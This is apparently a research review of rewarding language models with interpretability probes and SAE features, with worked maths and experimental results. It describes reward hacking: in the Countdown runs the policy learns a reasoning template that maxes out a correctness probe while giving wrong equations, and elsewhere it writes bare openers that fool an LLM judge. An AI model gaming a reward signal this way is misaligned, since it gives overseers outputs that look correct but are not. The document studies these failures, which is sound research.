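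Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation of why an SAE might represent the phrase and not the reasoning. Suppose all reasoning texts share a cue, such as the word "wait", which adds a fixed amount a along one direction. The reasoning itself differs from text to text, and adds a random pattern of overall size b spread over n other directions. Assume that the SAE's dictionary contains exactly the right directions. A penalty of weight λ on the total size of z then shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is one large coefficient, so it survives. The reasoning consists of n small ones, each typically about b/√n, and the expected share of its squared size that survives is at most

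2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

and φ is the standard normal density. With b = 1 and λ = 0.2, for example, the limit is 48% when n is 100 and 0.3% when n is 900. A cue with a = 1 keeps a coefficient of 0.9 in both cases. Real SAEs and real reasoning are much messier, and Ma and colleagues present the model only as motivation for their experiments.

Counterexamples can also improve labels. *SAGE* (2025) presents an AI agent that writes a label, tests it on new texts and revises it. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Gemma-2-2B "multithreading synchronization", which means coordinating parts of a program that run at the same time. The agent confirmed that the feature is active on locks in several programming languages. It then tried "He turned the lock on the door", which didn't activate the feature, so it limited the label to code. The agent can correct only the mistakes it tests for, and a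 policy in training may come across others.

### Searching for the strongest input

Researchers first looked for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly in image classifiers. In *feature visualisation*, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, then look at the picture to see what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that these pictures can mislead. They modified a network so that its units responded normally to photographs but had arbitrary visualisations, such as the Mona Lisa, which lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. In the first two thirds of an unmodified network's layers, visualisations of a class produced activations no more similar to those from photographs of that class than to those from unrelated photographs.

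They also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its highest and lowest points are not enough to predict its value anywhere else. A rewarded feature poses the opposite problem, because its label comes from ordinary inputs but the reward pushes the policy towards the highest activations, where the label may never have been tested.

Text is harder to optimise than images because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for 12-token prompts that strongly activate a unit of the model Pythia-12B and are still reasonably probable as text. One neuron responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". They found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example".

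*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method and two improved versions of it to 205 SAE features. For about 95% of the features, the search found a text that activated the feature more strongly than any example from a large corpus. The search also avoids the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, because its result doesn't depend on which texts a collection contains.

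An input can activate a feature more strongly than the top corpus examples without contradicting the feature's label. The top examples for one feature name recent celebrities, and the search found that mentions of famous people from the past activate it even more, so the feature is only broader than the examples suggest. Neuronpedia's description of another feature was misleading. That feature is active mostly on the number "1", and the texts GPT-4o wrote from the description barely activated it.

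The limit on fluency was also loose. Graham and colleagues measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token, and accepted values from 3 to 9. Thompson and colleagues found an average of 3.7 for 12-token passages of ordinary text, so a language model might rarely generate some of the winning texts.

### What a policy can reach

An odd text that activates a feature can affect a policy's training only if the policy writes it. The searches for one-token edits and optimised prompts used the network's internals to choose promising tokens, whereas a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning learns only from the texts it produces. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that a language model gives every text some probability, but that this makes little practical difference if the probability is negligible. For example, a text with a probability of one in a million has about a 1%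 chance of appearing in 10,000 samples.

A text's probability can fall quickly as the reading rises. For one neuron, Thompson and colleagues found a text with a reading of 2.59 and a perplexity of 82, which means that Pythia-12B gave each token a probability of about 1 in 82 on average. The text with the highest reading, 6.71, was gibberish with a perplexity of about 157,000. Over 12 tokens, the gibberish is roughly 10³⁹ times less probable than the first text.

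Suppose someone rewarded a policy for this neuron's reading, with Pythia-12B as both the reference model and the frozen reading model. The readings differ by 4.12, so under the formula for the best possible policy, the reward multiplies the odds of the gibberish against the first text by exp(4.12/β). This offsets a factor of 10³⁹ only if β is below about 0.045. Without a KL penalty, the gibberish's low probability would not count against it, but the policy would never produce it by chance at the start of training.

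However, the policy could get there in several steps. The same search found texts with readings of 3.93, 4.71 and 5.89, at perplexities of about 260, 550 and 2,100, and some of these share most of their words. If training makes one of them common, a slightly stranger variant with a higher reading may become common enough to appear in the samples. *The Invisible Leash* notes that training can raise a text's probability from negligible to observable. A text is much harder to reach if the reading stays at zero until every token is in place, because no intermediate text earns a reward.

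The off-label texts most likely to cause trouble are therefore those the policy already writes occasionally. A model solving a maths problem will seldom write "UITableView", but it will often write "Let's break down", and rewarding one of the supposed reasoning features could make it write that phrase more often. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar result in an experiment where the reward came from a language model judge instead of a feature. During training, the policy ended up writing little more than openers such as "Solution", which the judge consistently rewarded.

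## How rewarding a feature changes the texts that activate it

A model that sometimes writes "Let's break down" may write it in every solution after training, or hardly more often than before. How much the phrase spreads depends on how common it was before training, how strongly it activates the feature compared with other texts, and how strong the KL penalty is.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

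Take a single prompt, and let a(y) be the reading that a frozen reading model gives for text y. If this reading is the whole reward, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) · a(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the probabilities must sum to 1. The derivation here follows *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). Add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to enforce the constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

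a(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since λ and β are the same for every text, log π(y) must equal log π_ref(y) + a(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the formula used earlier, with the reading as the reward:

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(a(y) / β)

A text's probability after training depends on its probability before training and how strongly it activates the feature. Whether the feature's label fits the text affects that probability only through the activation.

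Suppose that before training, a feature's label fits 95% of the texts that activate it. Those texts all have a reading of 6, and the other 5% have a reading of 10. With β = 1, the reward multiplies the odds of an off-label text by exp(4), or about 55, and label precision falls from 95% to 26%. With β = 4, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, and precision falls only to 87.5%. Each text has the same reading as before, so the drop is entirely due to text shift.

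If the readings are swapped, the texts that fit the label have a reading of 10 and the others a reading of 6. Training with the same reward and penalty (β = 1) then raises label precision to 99.9%.

When readings vary within each group, the result depends on an average over each group:

new odds = old odds × (average of exp(a/β) over texts that fit) / (average of exp(a/β) over texts that don't)

Here "odds" means the odds that an activating text fits the label. Each average depends mainly on the group's mean reading when β is large compared with the spread of the readings, and on the group's highest readings when β is small. Suppose the 95% still have a reading of 6, but the off-label texts consist of 4.9% with a reading of 3 and 0.1% with a reading of 12. Precision rises to 97% at β = 4, but falls to 70% at β = 1 and to below 1% at β = 0.5. Because the off-label texts have the lower mean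 reading, comparing only the means would lead one to expect precision to rise in all three cases.

A feature's readings affect the trained policy only through their differences divided by β, so multiplying the readings by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A penalty that is strong for a probe, whose readings lie between 0 and 1, may be far too weak for an SAE feature with readings in the tens.

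The penalty also weakens if researchers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which lets the policy keep moving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that k rounds of this are equivalent to dividing β by k, if each round reaches its optimum. In the first example, a single round at β = 4 lowers label precision by only a few points, but four rounds would lower it to 26%. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference model gave a much better true reward than lowering β. The formula assumes that training runs to completion, while real training usually stops earlier and may take a different route.

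### Rare texts with high readings

In the first example, off-label texts make up half of the activating texts when β equals the difference in readings divided by the logarithm of the starting odds, 4 / ln(19) = 1.36. If they had started at one in 10,000 instead of one in 20, this threshold would be 0.43. Making the off-label texts 500 times rarer lowers the threshold by only a factor of about three, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. But it makes the texts much harder to find beforehand, since a random sample of 1,000 activating texts would have a 90% chance of containing none.

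*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for rewards that come from a language model judge. In its simplest case, a model almost always writes a good output, but with total probability ε it writes one of K bad outputs, all of which the judge overrates. The judge's average error on the model's ordinary outputs is tiny, yet a policy trained hard enough on its scores writes almost only bad outputs. Correcting the judge by having people label ordinary outputs takes roughly 1/ε times as many labels as the best way of choosing what to label.

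Their own method is to label outputs that an optimised policy might favour. For each output, they calculate the highest probability that a policy optimised for any plausible corrected reward would give it, then sample outputs in proportion to these probabilities. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores for bad outputs, while correcting it with samples from the starting model did not. The mathematics is not specific to judges, so a feature label that researchers have checked only on the starting model's texts has the same weakness.

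A more extreme problem can occur, but only when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the reward rises. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the average reward grows without limit while the KL divergence stays small. The policy puts a very small probability on texts with enormous rewards, which raises the average a lot but adds little to the KL divergence. A probe's reading cannot exceed 1, so using it as the reward cannot cause this problem. An SAE feature's reading usually has no upper limit, which is a reason to cap it before using it as a reward.

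### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for cases where performance on the true goal first improves and then gets worse as training increases an imperfect reward.

The first example doesn't produce this curve, because it leaves out texts that don't activate the feature. Suppose these texts make up 80% of what the model writes, have a reading of 0 and never fit the label. Another 19% fit the label and have a reading of 6, and the remaining 1% don't fit it and have a reading of 10. Label precision again starts at 95%.

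| β | Inactive | Active, label fits | Active, label doesn't fit | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 19% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 45% | 48% | 7% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 13% | 63% | 24% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 26% | 74% | 26% |

For the label "the answer is correct", the share of correct answers rises from 19% to 63% as β falls to 2, then drops to 26% as β falls further. Label precision declines throughout. Someone who tracked only the policy's accuracy would see improvement until β reached 2, even though the label was already becoming less reliable.

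Karwowski and colleagues explain the curve geometrically. Each policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases fastest in one direction. If the directions for the rewarded quantity and the true goal are less than 90 degrees apart, a policy that starts in the interior and moves in the rewarded direction also makes progress toward the true goal. Eventually it reaches a face and has to move along it. From then on, the rewarded quantity may keep rising while the true goal falls. In the table, the policies lie in a triangle with one corner for each kind of text. At first, training mostly moves the policy away from the "inactive" corner, which also advances the true goal. Once few inactive texts remain, training mostly replaces on-label texts with off-label ones.

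The curve is common but far from universal. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, on rewards that differed from the true one by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They also derived a rule for when to stop training, which prevented the fall in every case. The rule requires an upper bound on how far the two rewards differ. It is also conservative, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment.

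Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. The rewarded quantity must correlate with the true goal in the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if training on that quantity produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. Performance on the true goal doesn't have to improve first. The definition suits features well, since a feature's label rests on an association that somebody observed in ordinary text. They also prove that a penalty for leaving the base policy can guarantee an improvement on the true goal, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Their theory favours a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than the KL divergence when the policy strongly favours something the base policy rarely did.

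When a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, its accuracy rises and then falls. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, solve each maths problem several times and rewarded the most common answer. Agreement is a property of the outputs, not a feature of the activations, but it stood in for correctness as a feature labelled "the answer is correct" would. At first, accuracy on three sets of competition problems matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the true answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed the fall to about 1,000 steps at best, but did not prevent it.

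The formula explains both phases. If the most common answer has probability p, the best policy raises it to p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p). With β = 0.5, an answer's probability rises from 40% to 83%, whether the answer is right or wrong. He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, this time rewarding its confidence in its own text. On 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's top-ranked answer was right, and only made the model more confident in it.

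Other measures of confidence failed in ways that follow from their formulas. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives short texts a higher score, and the model trained on this measure wrote answers that were too short. Measures that average confidence over tokens reward repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict, and models trained on them filled their answers with repeated text.

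### A correctness probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy ran the most direct test of what happens to a feature's label, in a project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course that they finished in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle gives three or four small integers and a target, and the model must write an equation that uses every number exactly once and equals the target. A program called the *verifier* gives a score of 1 to a correct equation, 0.1 to a wrong one that it can parse, and 0 to anything else.

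The experiment starts from two models. The *supervised model* learned to solve puzzles from worked examples, and its first answer was right 29% of the time on held-out puzzles. The *verifier-trained model* is the supervised model after 100 steps of reinforcement learning with the verifier's score as the reward, which raised this figure to 55%.

The probe is linear and reads the activations of layer 16 at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the first answer. Its AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution gets a higher reading than a random wrong one, was 0.98 on the verifier-trained model's solutions to 406 held-out puzzles. Reading the activations at random points in the reasoning gave only 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5.

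Sampling 16 solutions per puzzle and keeping the one with the highest probe reading raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only if the reading was above 0.86, which was about half the time, 98% of its answers were correct, an accuracy that few labels in the literature match.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the reading as the whole reward for 100 steps. They started run A from the verifier-trained model and run B from the supervised model. They recorded the verifier's score but didn't use it in training.

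| Step | Run A: probe reading | Run A: verifier's score | Run B: probe reading | Run B: verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In both runs the average reading reached 0.99 while the verifier's score fell. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as Goodhart's law, delayed in run A and immediate in run B. The result fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking better than the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues describe. The verifier's score improved by only 0.01 in run A before it fell, and in run B it fell from the start. The probe also did not track accuracy during the first 30 steps of run A. Its reading rose by 0.10 while the verifier's score went from 0.57 to 0.53, and the two figures were equal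 at one point by coincidence.

Yeung and Ramaswamy report two figures for the loss in run A because they measured it in two ways. The verifier's average score fell 25 points during training, from 0.572 to 0.321, and the share of held-out puzzles where the first answer was right fell 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%.

Part of the difference comes from the 0.1 that the verifier gives for wrong answers it can parse. If it could parse all of them, scores of 0.572 and 0.321 would correspond to accuracies of 52.4% and 24.6%, a fall of 28 points. The rest presumably comes from using different puzzles. For run B, the held-out figure fell from 29.0% before training to 7.3% after it, a loss of 22 points.

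These figures also give a rough estimate of the label's precision. Since the average reading was 0.99, at most a tenth of the solutions can have had a reading below 0.9, so nearly all of them activated the probe strongly. The label "the answer is correct" was true of about a quarter of the solutions in run A and one in fourteen in run B.

### How the policy raised the reading

After run B, the model's solutions followed a template. Given the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, the verifier-trained model gave the correct answer, 97 − 46 + 11. The model from run B began with "Let me analyze this step by step", wrote a numbered list, and then gave an equation that used 97 twice and did not equal 62.

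To measure this, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven markers each solution contained. The markers include "let me", "therefore", numbered steps and verification phrases such as "this works". They compared 8,000 solutions from the verifier-trained model with 8,000 from run B.

| | Verifier-trained model | After run B |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of markers | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Solutions with at least three markers | 15% | 100% |
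| Wrong solutions with at least three markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

They conclude that the probe had learned the structured style of correct solutions instead of the mathematics, and that the policy produced only the style. Their figures support the second claim better than the first. In the verifier-trained model's solutions, a correlation of 0.32 means that the number of markers accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness. Their percentages imply that about 17% of its correct solutions had at least three markers, against 12.5% of its wrong ones. A probe that responded only to these markers could not have had an AUROC of 0.98, so it must also have responded to something else, which the policy either learned to imitate or no longer needed.

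The fall in the correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Run B began from the supervised model, so comparing it with the verifier-trained model doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the probe. And when every solution has at least three markers and fewer than one in twelve is right, there is little variation left to correlate. A more direct test would be to add the markers to wrong solutions and measure how much the probe's reading rises, much as Ma and colleagues inserted tokens into web text to test reasoning features. The probe's AUROC on the new solutions would also help, since the correlation in the table is for the markers, not the probe.

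Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the model learned to give many answers per solution in run A and one in run B, and they count these as two further ways of exploiting the probe. Neither is likely to exploit the probe, because it reads the activations before the first answer, and nothing the model writes afterwards can change the reading. Their appendix attributes the repeated answers to a mismatch in how the evaluation software detects the end of a text.

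Their explanation of why the policy could exploit the probe is more convincing. The probe's training examples came from a model whose correct solutions tended to be well structured. Few examples were neat but wrong, or messy but correct, so it was hard for the probe to learn the difference between correctness and good structure. They suggest training the probe on solutions rewritten in uniform, neutral prose, but did not try it.

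Text shift may not be the only cause of the increase, because the reading model changed along with the policy. Yeung and Ramaswamy would have needed to run the original model on the final solutions to measure how much of the increase came from activation shift.

The strength of the penalty probably mattered too. All the runs used β = 0.001. At the optimum, if a wrong solution's reading is 0.01 higher than a correct one's, its probability relative to the correct one is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000. A hundred training steps won't reach that optimum, but the penalty did little to stop the policy from moving towards it. By contrast, keeping the best of 16 solutions increased accuracy, and it can make no solution more than 16 times as likely as before.

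Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the contrast to whether the policy has "gradient access" to the probe, meaning that the probe's reading influences the policy's updates. That may explain it, but the runs with the probe as reward also optimised the reading much harder than selection did, which could also explain the contrast. A run with a much larger β would help to tell the two explanations apart. Work with hallucination probes has shown that using a probe as the reward does not always cause a collapse of this size.

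### Combining the probe with a verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two designs that use the probe in training without making it the whole reward, both starting from the supervised model. In the first, the reward is the verifier's score multiplied by the probe's reading. A wrong solution gets at most 0.1, so it can outscore a correct one only if the correct one's reading is below 0.1. Among correct solutions, a higher reading still means a higher reward, so the policy can gain by adopting whatever style raises the reading.

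In the second design, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and only the four with the highest readings affect the update. The verifier's score is still the reward. This resembles choosing the best of 16, except that the selection happens during training.

Neither run collapsed. On 500 puzzles, the first answer was right 61.1% of the time in the product run and 59.8% in the selection run, compared with 58.3% for the model trained on the verifier alone. With one solution counted per puzzle, these gains could be due to chance. The average number of answers per solution also fell by half in the selection run, from 1.83 to 0.91, but the problem with the evaluation software makes that figure hard to interpret.

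Both designs need the exact verifier throughout training, and anyone who has one has little need for the probe. Neither design helps with tasks that lack an exact verifier, such as open-ended writing, where an internal feature would be most valuable. A third design, which Yeung and Ramaswamy did not run, would use the probe only to reduce random variation in the updates. Each solution's reward would still be the verifier's score, but the training program would subtract from it the average probe reading of the other solutions to the same puzzle. In theory, this subtraction leaves the goal of training unchanged.

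### Did the probe's direction become causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training changed the causal effect of the probe's direction. Adding the direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy before run A, but they argue that it did afterwards. Text shift alone can't produce such a change.

They let the model finish its reasoning, added the probe's direction to the layer 16 activations at that point, and had the model continue to its answer. They compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after adding a random direction of the same size. A strength of 1 means the added vector is as long as an average activation vector.

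| Strength | Before run A: probe direction | Before run A: random direction | After run A: probe direction | After run A: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

Their claim is based on the 8.3-point gap at strength 1 after run A. Before run A, the three gaps ranged from −7.2 to +2.1 points, and they treat this as the range expected if the direction has no effect.

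The evidence is weak. The first test used 97 unfinished solutions, and the paper gives no number for the second. If the second also used 97, the gap has a standard error of about 5.8 points and is roughly 1.4 standard errors from zero. The percentages in the second test fit 194 attempts better than 97, which would make sense if the model made two attempts at each solution. In that case the gap is at most 2.0 standard errors from zero. This gap is also the largest of three, and at strength 2 the gap has the opposite sign.

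Most of the gap comes from the random direction doing worse. Compared with no steering, accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the probe's direction and 6.7 points lower with the random direction. So even if the gap is real, the probe's direction barely improved the answers, and the gap may be better evidence about the random direction than about the probe's.

As a control, Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the second test with the direction of another probe, which they had trained to predict correctness from words like "perfect" and "this works" but had not used as a reward. Its gap at strength 1 was −1.5 points. They take this as evidence that only the rewarded direction became causal, but the two gaps differ by only 1.2 to 1.6 standard errors. At this strength, on the same model, the random directions in the two tests gave accuracies of 17.0% and 25.8%, a larger difference than the effect they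 claim. The effect may be real, but establishing it would take many more puzzles and many random directions.

### SAE features as rewards

The Countdown feature is a probe. There is less evidence about rewarding SAE features, and it is weaker. The robot study described earlier, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, involved no training, and choosing movements by SAE features led to success in one of four trials.

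Choosing movements by randomly selected features worked as well as using the chosen features, with one success in four trials each. The researchers' own sampling procedure, which involves no such choice, succeeded in three of four. This looks more like a reward with no useful information about which movement to pick than like Goodhart's law, where the reward favours bad actions. With so few trials, even the difference between one success and the unmodified model's four could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.14 on a standard test).

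A more encouraging result comes from *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, and *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, the same developer's documentation for the SAE. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, and the work has had little outside scrutiny. The developer trained an SAE on Qwen3.5-4B and had the model answer 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The developer then picked the ten features whose activity was highest on correct answers relative to wrong ones, and the ten with the largest difference in the other direction. The reward signal is the total activity of the first ten minus that of the second ten. On 100 other questions, its rank correlation with correctness was 0.54.

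The developer then trained the model for 100 steps with three rewards and tested each version on 100 questions. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 74%, and adding a tenth of the SAE signal gave 76%. Accuracy was 65% when the added signal was instead a tenth of the activations' similarity to a single direction that separates right from wrong answers.

The 11-point gap between the two signals is weak evidence for the post's claim that the SAE turns a readable signal into one that is safe to reward. Each figure comes from a single run, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the direction came from layer 13 whereas the SAE reads layer 18. The two-point advantage over rewarding correct answers alone is a difference of two questions.

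A longer run that rewarded the SAE signal at every token raised accuracy from 64% to 83% on 500 questions. There was no matching run without the signal, so its contribution to the gain is unknown. The model made no progress for the first 232 steps, until the developer tripled the learning rate. The signal then rose from −0.02 to a peak of 0.58, while the share of correct answers during training rose from 55% to 75%.

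Rewarding these features was at least compatible with better answers when the reward also included a check on the final answer. That is a much easier test than the one the Countdown probe failed, because a policy that raised the signal with wrong answers would have lost the rest of its reward. The developer also tried 50 prompts designed to provoke cheating, such as demands for repetition or empty reasoning phrases. The trained model cheated on four and the original on two, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. The developer didn't measure the correlation between the signal and correctness again after training, so it is unknown whether the features were still more active on correct answers.

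## When a probe stays accurate after a policy is trained on it

By the end of the Countdown experiment, most answers with high probe readings were wrong. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire also rewarded a policy with probe readings, but their policy's behaviour improved. They wanted to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model makes up. Checking such claims is slow and expensive. They estimate that having Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the first 300 training steps with web searches would have cost at least $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for running the probes.

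### Four probes and a reward

The policy starts as Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers had it write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini split the answers into nearly 5 million short claims and checked each one twice. It labeled 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided, in some cases because the two checks gave different results.

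The researchers then showed Gemma its unsupported claims and asked it to keep, retract or correct each one. A *retraction* withdraws the specific claim and admits uncertainty, and a *correction* replaces the claim with a true one. Gemini graded 69% of the retractions as successful, but only 15% of the corrections. The researchers trained four probes on Gemini's grades.

| Probe | What a high reading should mean | Use in training |
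|---|---|---|
| Localisation | This token belongs to the same claim as the previous one | Finds the claims in an answer |
| Classification | This claim is made up | Chooses which claims to repair |
| Retraction | This retraction withdraws the actual mistake | Reward |
| Correction | This correction fixes the mistake and adds no new one | Reward |

Only the retraction and correction probes contribute to the reward, so the policy earns no reward by raising or lowering the reading for "this claim is made up".

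In each batch, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A frozen copy of Gemma processes the answers, and the first two probes flag claims that score at least 0.7. The policy then writes 32 repairs for each of about a thousand flagged claims, and training favours the repairs that get a higher reward than the others for the same claim.

The reward is the probe's reading multiplied by scores for legibility and substance, which the frozen copy assigns by reading the text. In practice, a repair that passes both checks gets its probe reading, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. An illegible repair gets −0.2. A repair gets zero if it is vague, mentions the fact-checking set-up, or does something other than what it announced. The checks cover whether a repair is specific but not whether it is true, so the probes are the only part of the reward that tracks facts.

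Retractions are easier than corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for a retraction at about 0.62. They also added a penalty that grew whenever retractions made up more than 40% of the repairs. Their full results show why these limits were necessary. The table gives averages over three runs, with one repair per flagged claim. Its percentages are shares of the claims that the probe correctly flagged.

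| Training step | Corrected | Retracted | Total repaired | Made-up claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 16.4 |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% | 15.8 |

By step 60 the policy was retracting claims far more often than before training and correcting fewer. This was not what its developers wanted, but the retraction probe's label had not failed, because Gemini agreed that the retractions were good ones. The fault lay in how the reward weighed successful retractions against successful corrections. Between steps 60 and 360 their total hardly changed, but the share of successful corrections grew sixfold, presumably because of the growing deduction.

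### The reduction in hallucinations

The researchers' main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions, is for the trained policy running together with the probes. The probes flag claims as the policy writes and insert a repair after each flagged claim, often beginning with words like "actually, let me check that". The policy writes 32 candidates for each repair. The repair is a retraction or a correction, depending on which most of the candidates are, and the reward probes are used to select the best candidate of that type.

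The full results break the 58% reduction into three parts. The original model's answers contain 17.5 made-up claims on average. The trained policy writes 15.8 on its own, which accounts for 10 percentage points of the reduction. Inserting repairs into the answer lowers the number to 9.6, another 35 points, because the text that follows a repair contains fewer mistakes. The repairs themselves resolve 3.1 of the remaining claims but turn 0.9 true claims into errors. That leaves 7.4, a further net reduction of about 13 points.

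Much of the 35 points doesn't depend on training the policy. With the same probes and inserted repairs, the untrained model had 31% fewer hallucinations, mostly through the repairs' effect on later text. The trained policy had about 57% fewer with a single candidate per repair, so choosing among 32 added little. Ordinary supervised training on the repairs that Gemini had graded gave a 39% reduction in the one run evaluated, and didn't reduce the number of claims the model made up without inserted repairs.

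The 10-point improvement is the most interesting for a feature's label because the researchers rewarded only the repairs, yet the policy also made up fewer claims in its original answers. It made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 versus 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. In blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests barely changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

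Training also made the policy too likely to treat flagged claims as wrong. When the classification probe flagged a true claim, the original model left it unchanged in 29% to 44% of cases. The trained policy almost never did, which is unsurprising because keeping a claim earned no reward. In about 3% of answers, an inserted repair disrupted the text after it. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy corrected a detail, then falsely wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

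### Whether the probes still worked

During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma. Running them on the trained policy's own activations afterwards would take less compute, but Prasad and colleagues thought that a shift in those activations might degrade the probes they had optimised against.

The researchers had the trained policy write 32 candidates for each repair. They then used the reward probes to select the best candidate twice, once using the policy's activations and once using the original model's. Selecting with the policy's activations repaired 55.3% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 55.5% for the original model's. The paper's text describes a single run, but the full results list three, and the difference was less than one percentage point in each.

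The test compares rankings, so it would miss some changes in the label's accuracy. Suppose the policy's activations raised every reading by 0.2. The probes would still choose the same repairs, but a reading of 0.7 would no longer mean a 70% chance of success. Comparing two reading models on the same repairs would also miss a flaw that both share, such as giving high readings to a certain style of correction even when the correction is wrong.

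A worse ranking would also have been hard to detect. The trained policy already repaired 52.2% of the claims with a single attempt, so voting and choosing added only about three points, compared with nearly 14 for the untrained model. The gain may have shrunk because the trained policy's 32 candidates are more alike, or because the probes now separate its good repairs from its bad ones less well, which would be an early sign of the Countdown problem. Part of the difference also comes from the vote, which after training favoured corrections where retractions were more likely to succeed. Measuring the probes' AUROC on single repairs before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

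Even with the best of 32 candidates inserted into the answers, Gemini graded 42% of the repairs to real hallucinations as failures. Low probe scores on those failures would mean that the probes were still accurate and the policy was not good enough, while scores mostly near 0.95 would mean that the reward labels had become inaccurate.

The classification probe allows a more direct comparison. The researchers ran it on the trained policy's own activations and texts, so its results include both text shift and activation shift. They report its precision and recall after training, and the figures before training can be calculated from the counts in their full results. For example, before training the probe caught 10.9 made-up claims per answer and raised 1.2 false alarms, so its precision was 10.9 / 12.1, or 0.90.

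| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs kept separate from the answer | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Repairs inserted into the answer | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Label precision for "this claim is made up" hardly changed after training. The largest drop was in recall with inserted repairs, from 0.62 to 0.56. This happened because the number of detected made-up claims fell by a larger proportion than the number of undetected ones. Undetected made-up claims fell from 5.0 to 4.3 per answer with inserted repairs and from 6.6 to 6.2 without them. That number would have risen if the policy had learned to make things up in ways that the probe can't detect.

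Training a policy on two probes left a third, closely related probe almost as accurate as before. But the researchers had expected the third probe to keep working because it was never part of the reward. The probes that the policy was trained to activate were evaluated only with the ranking test.
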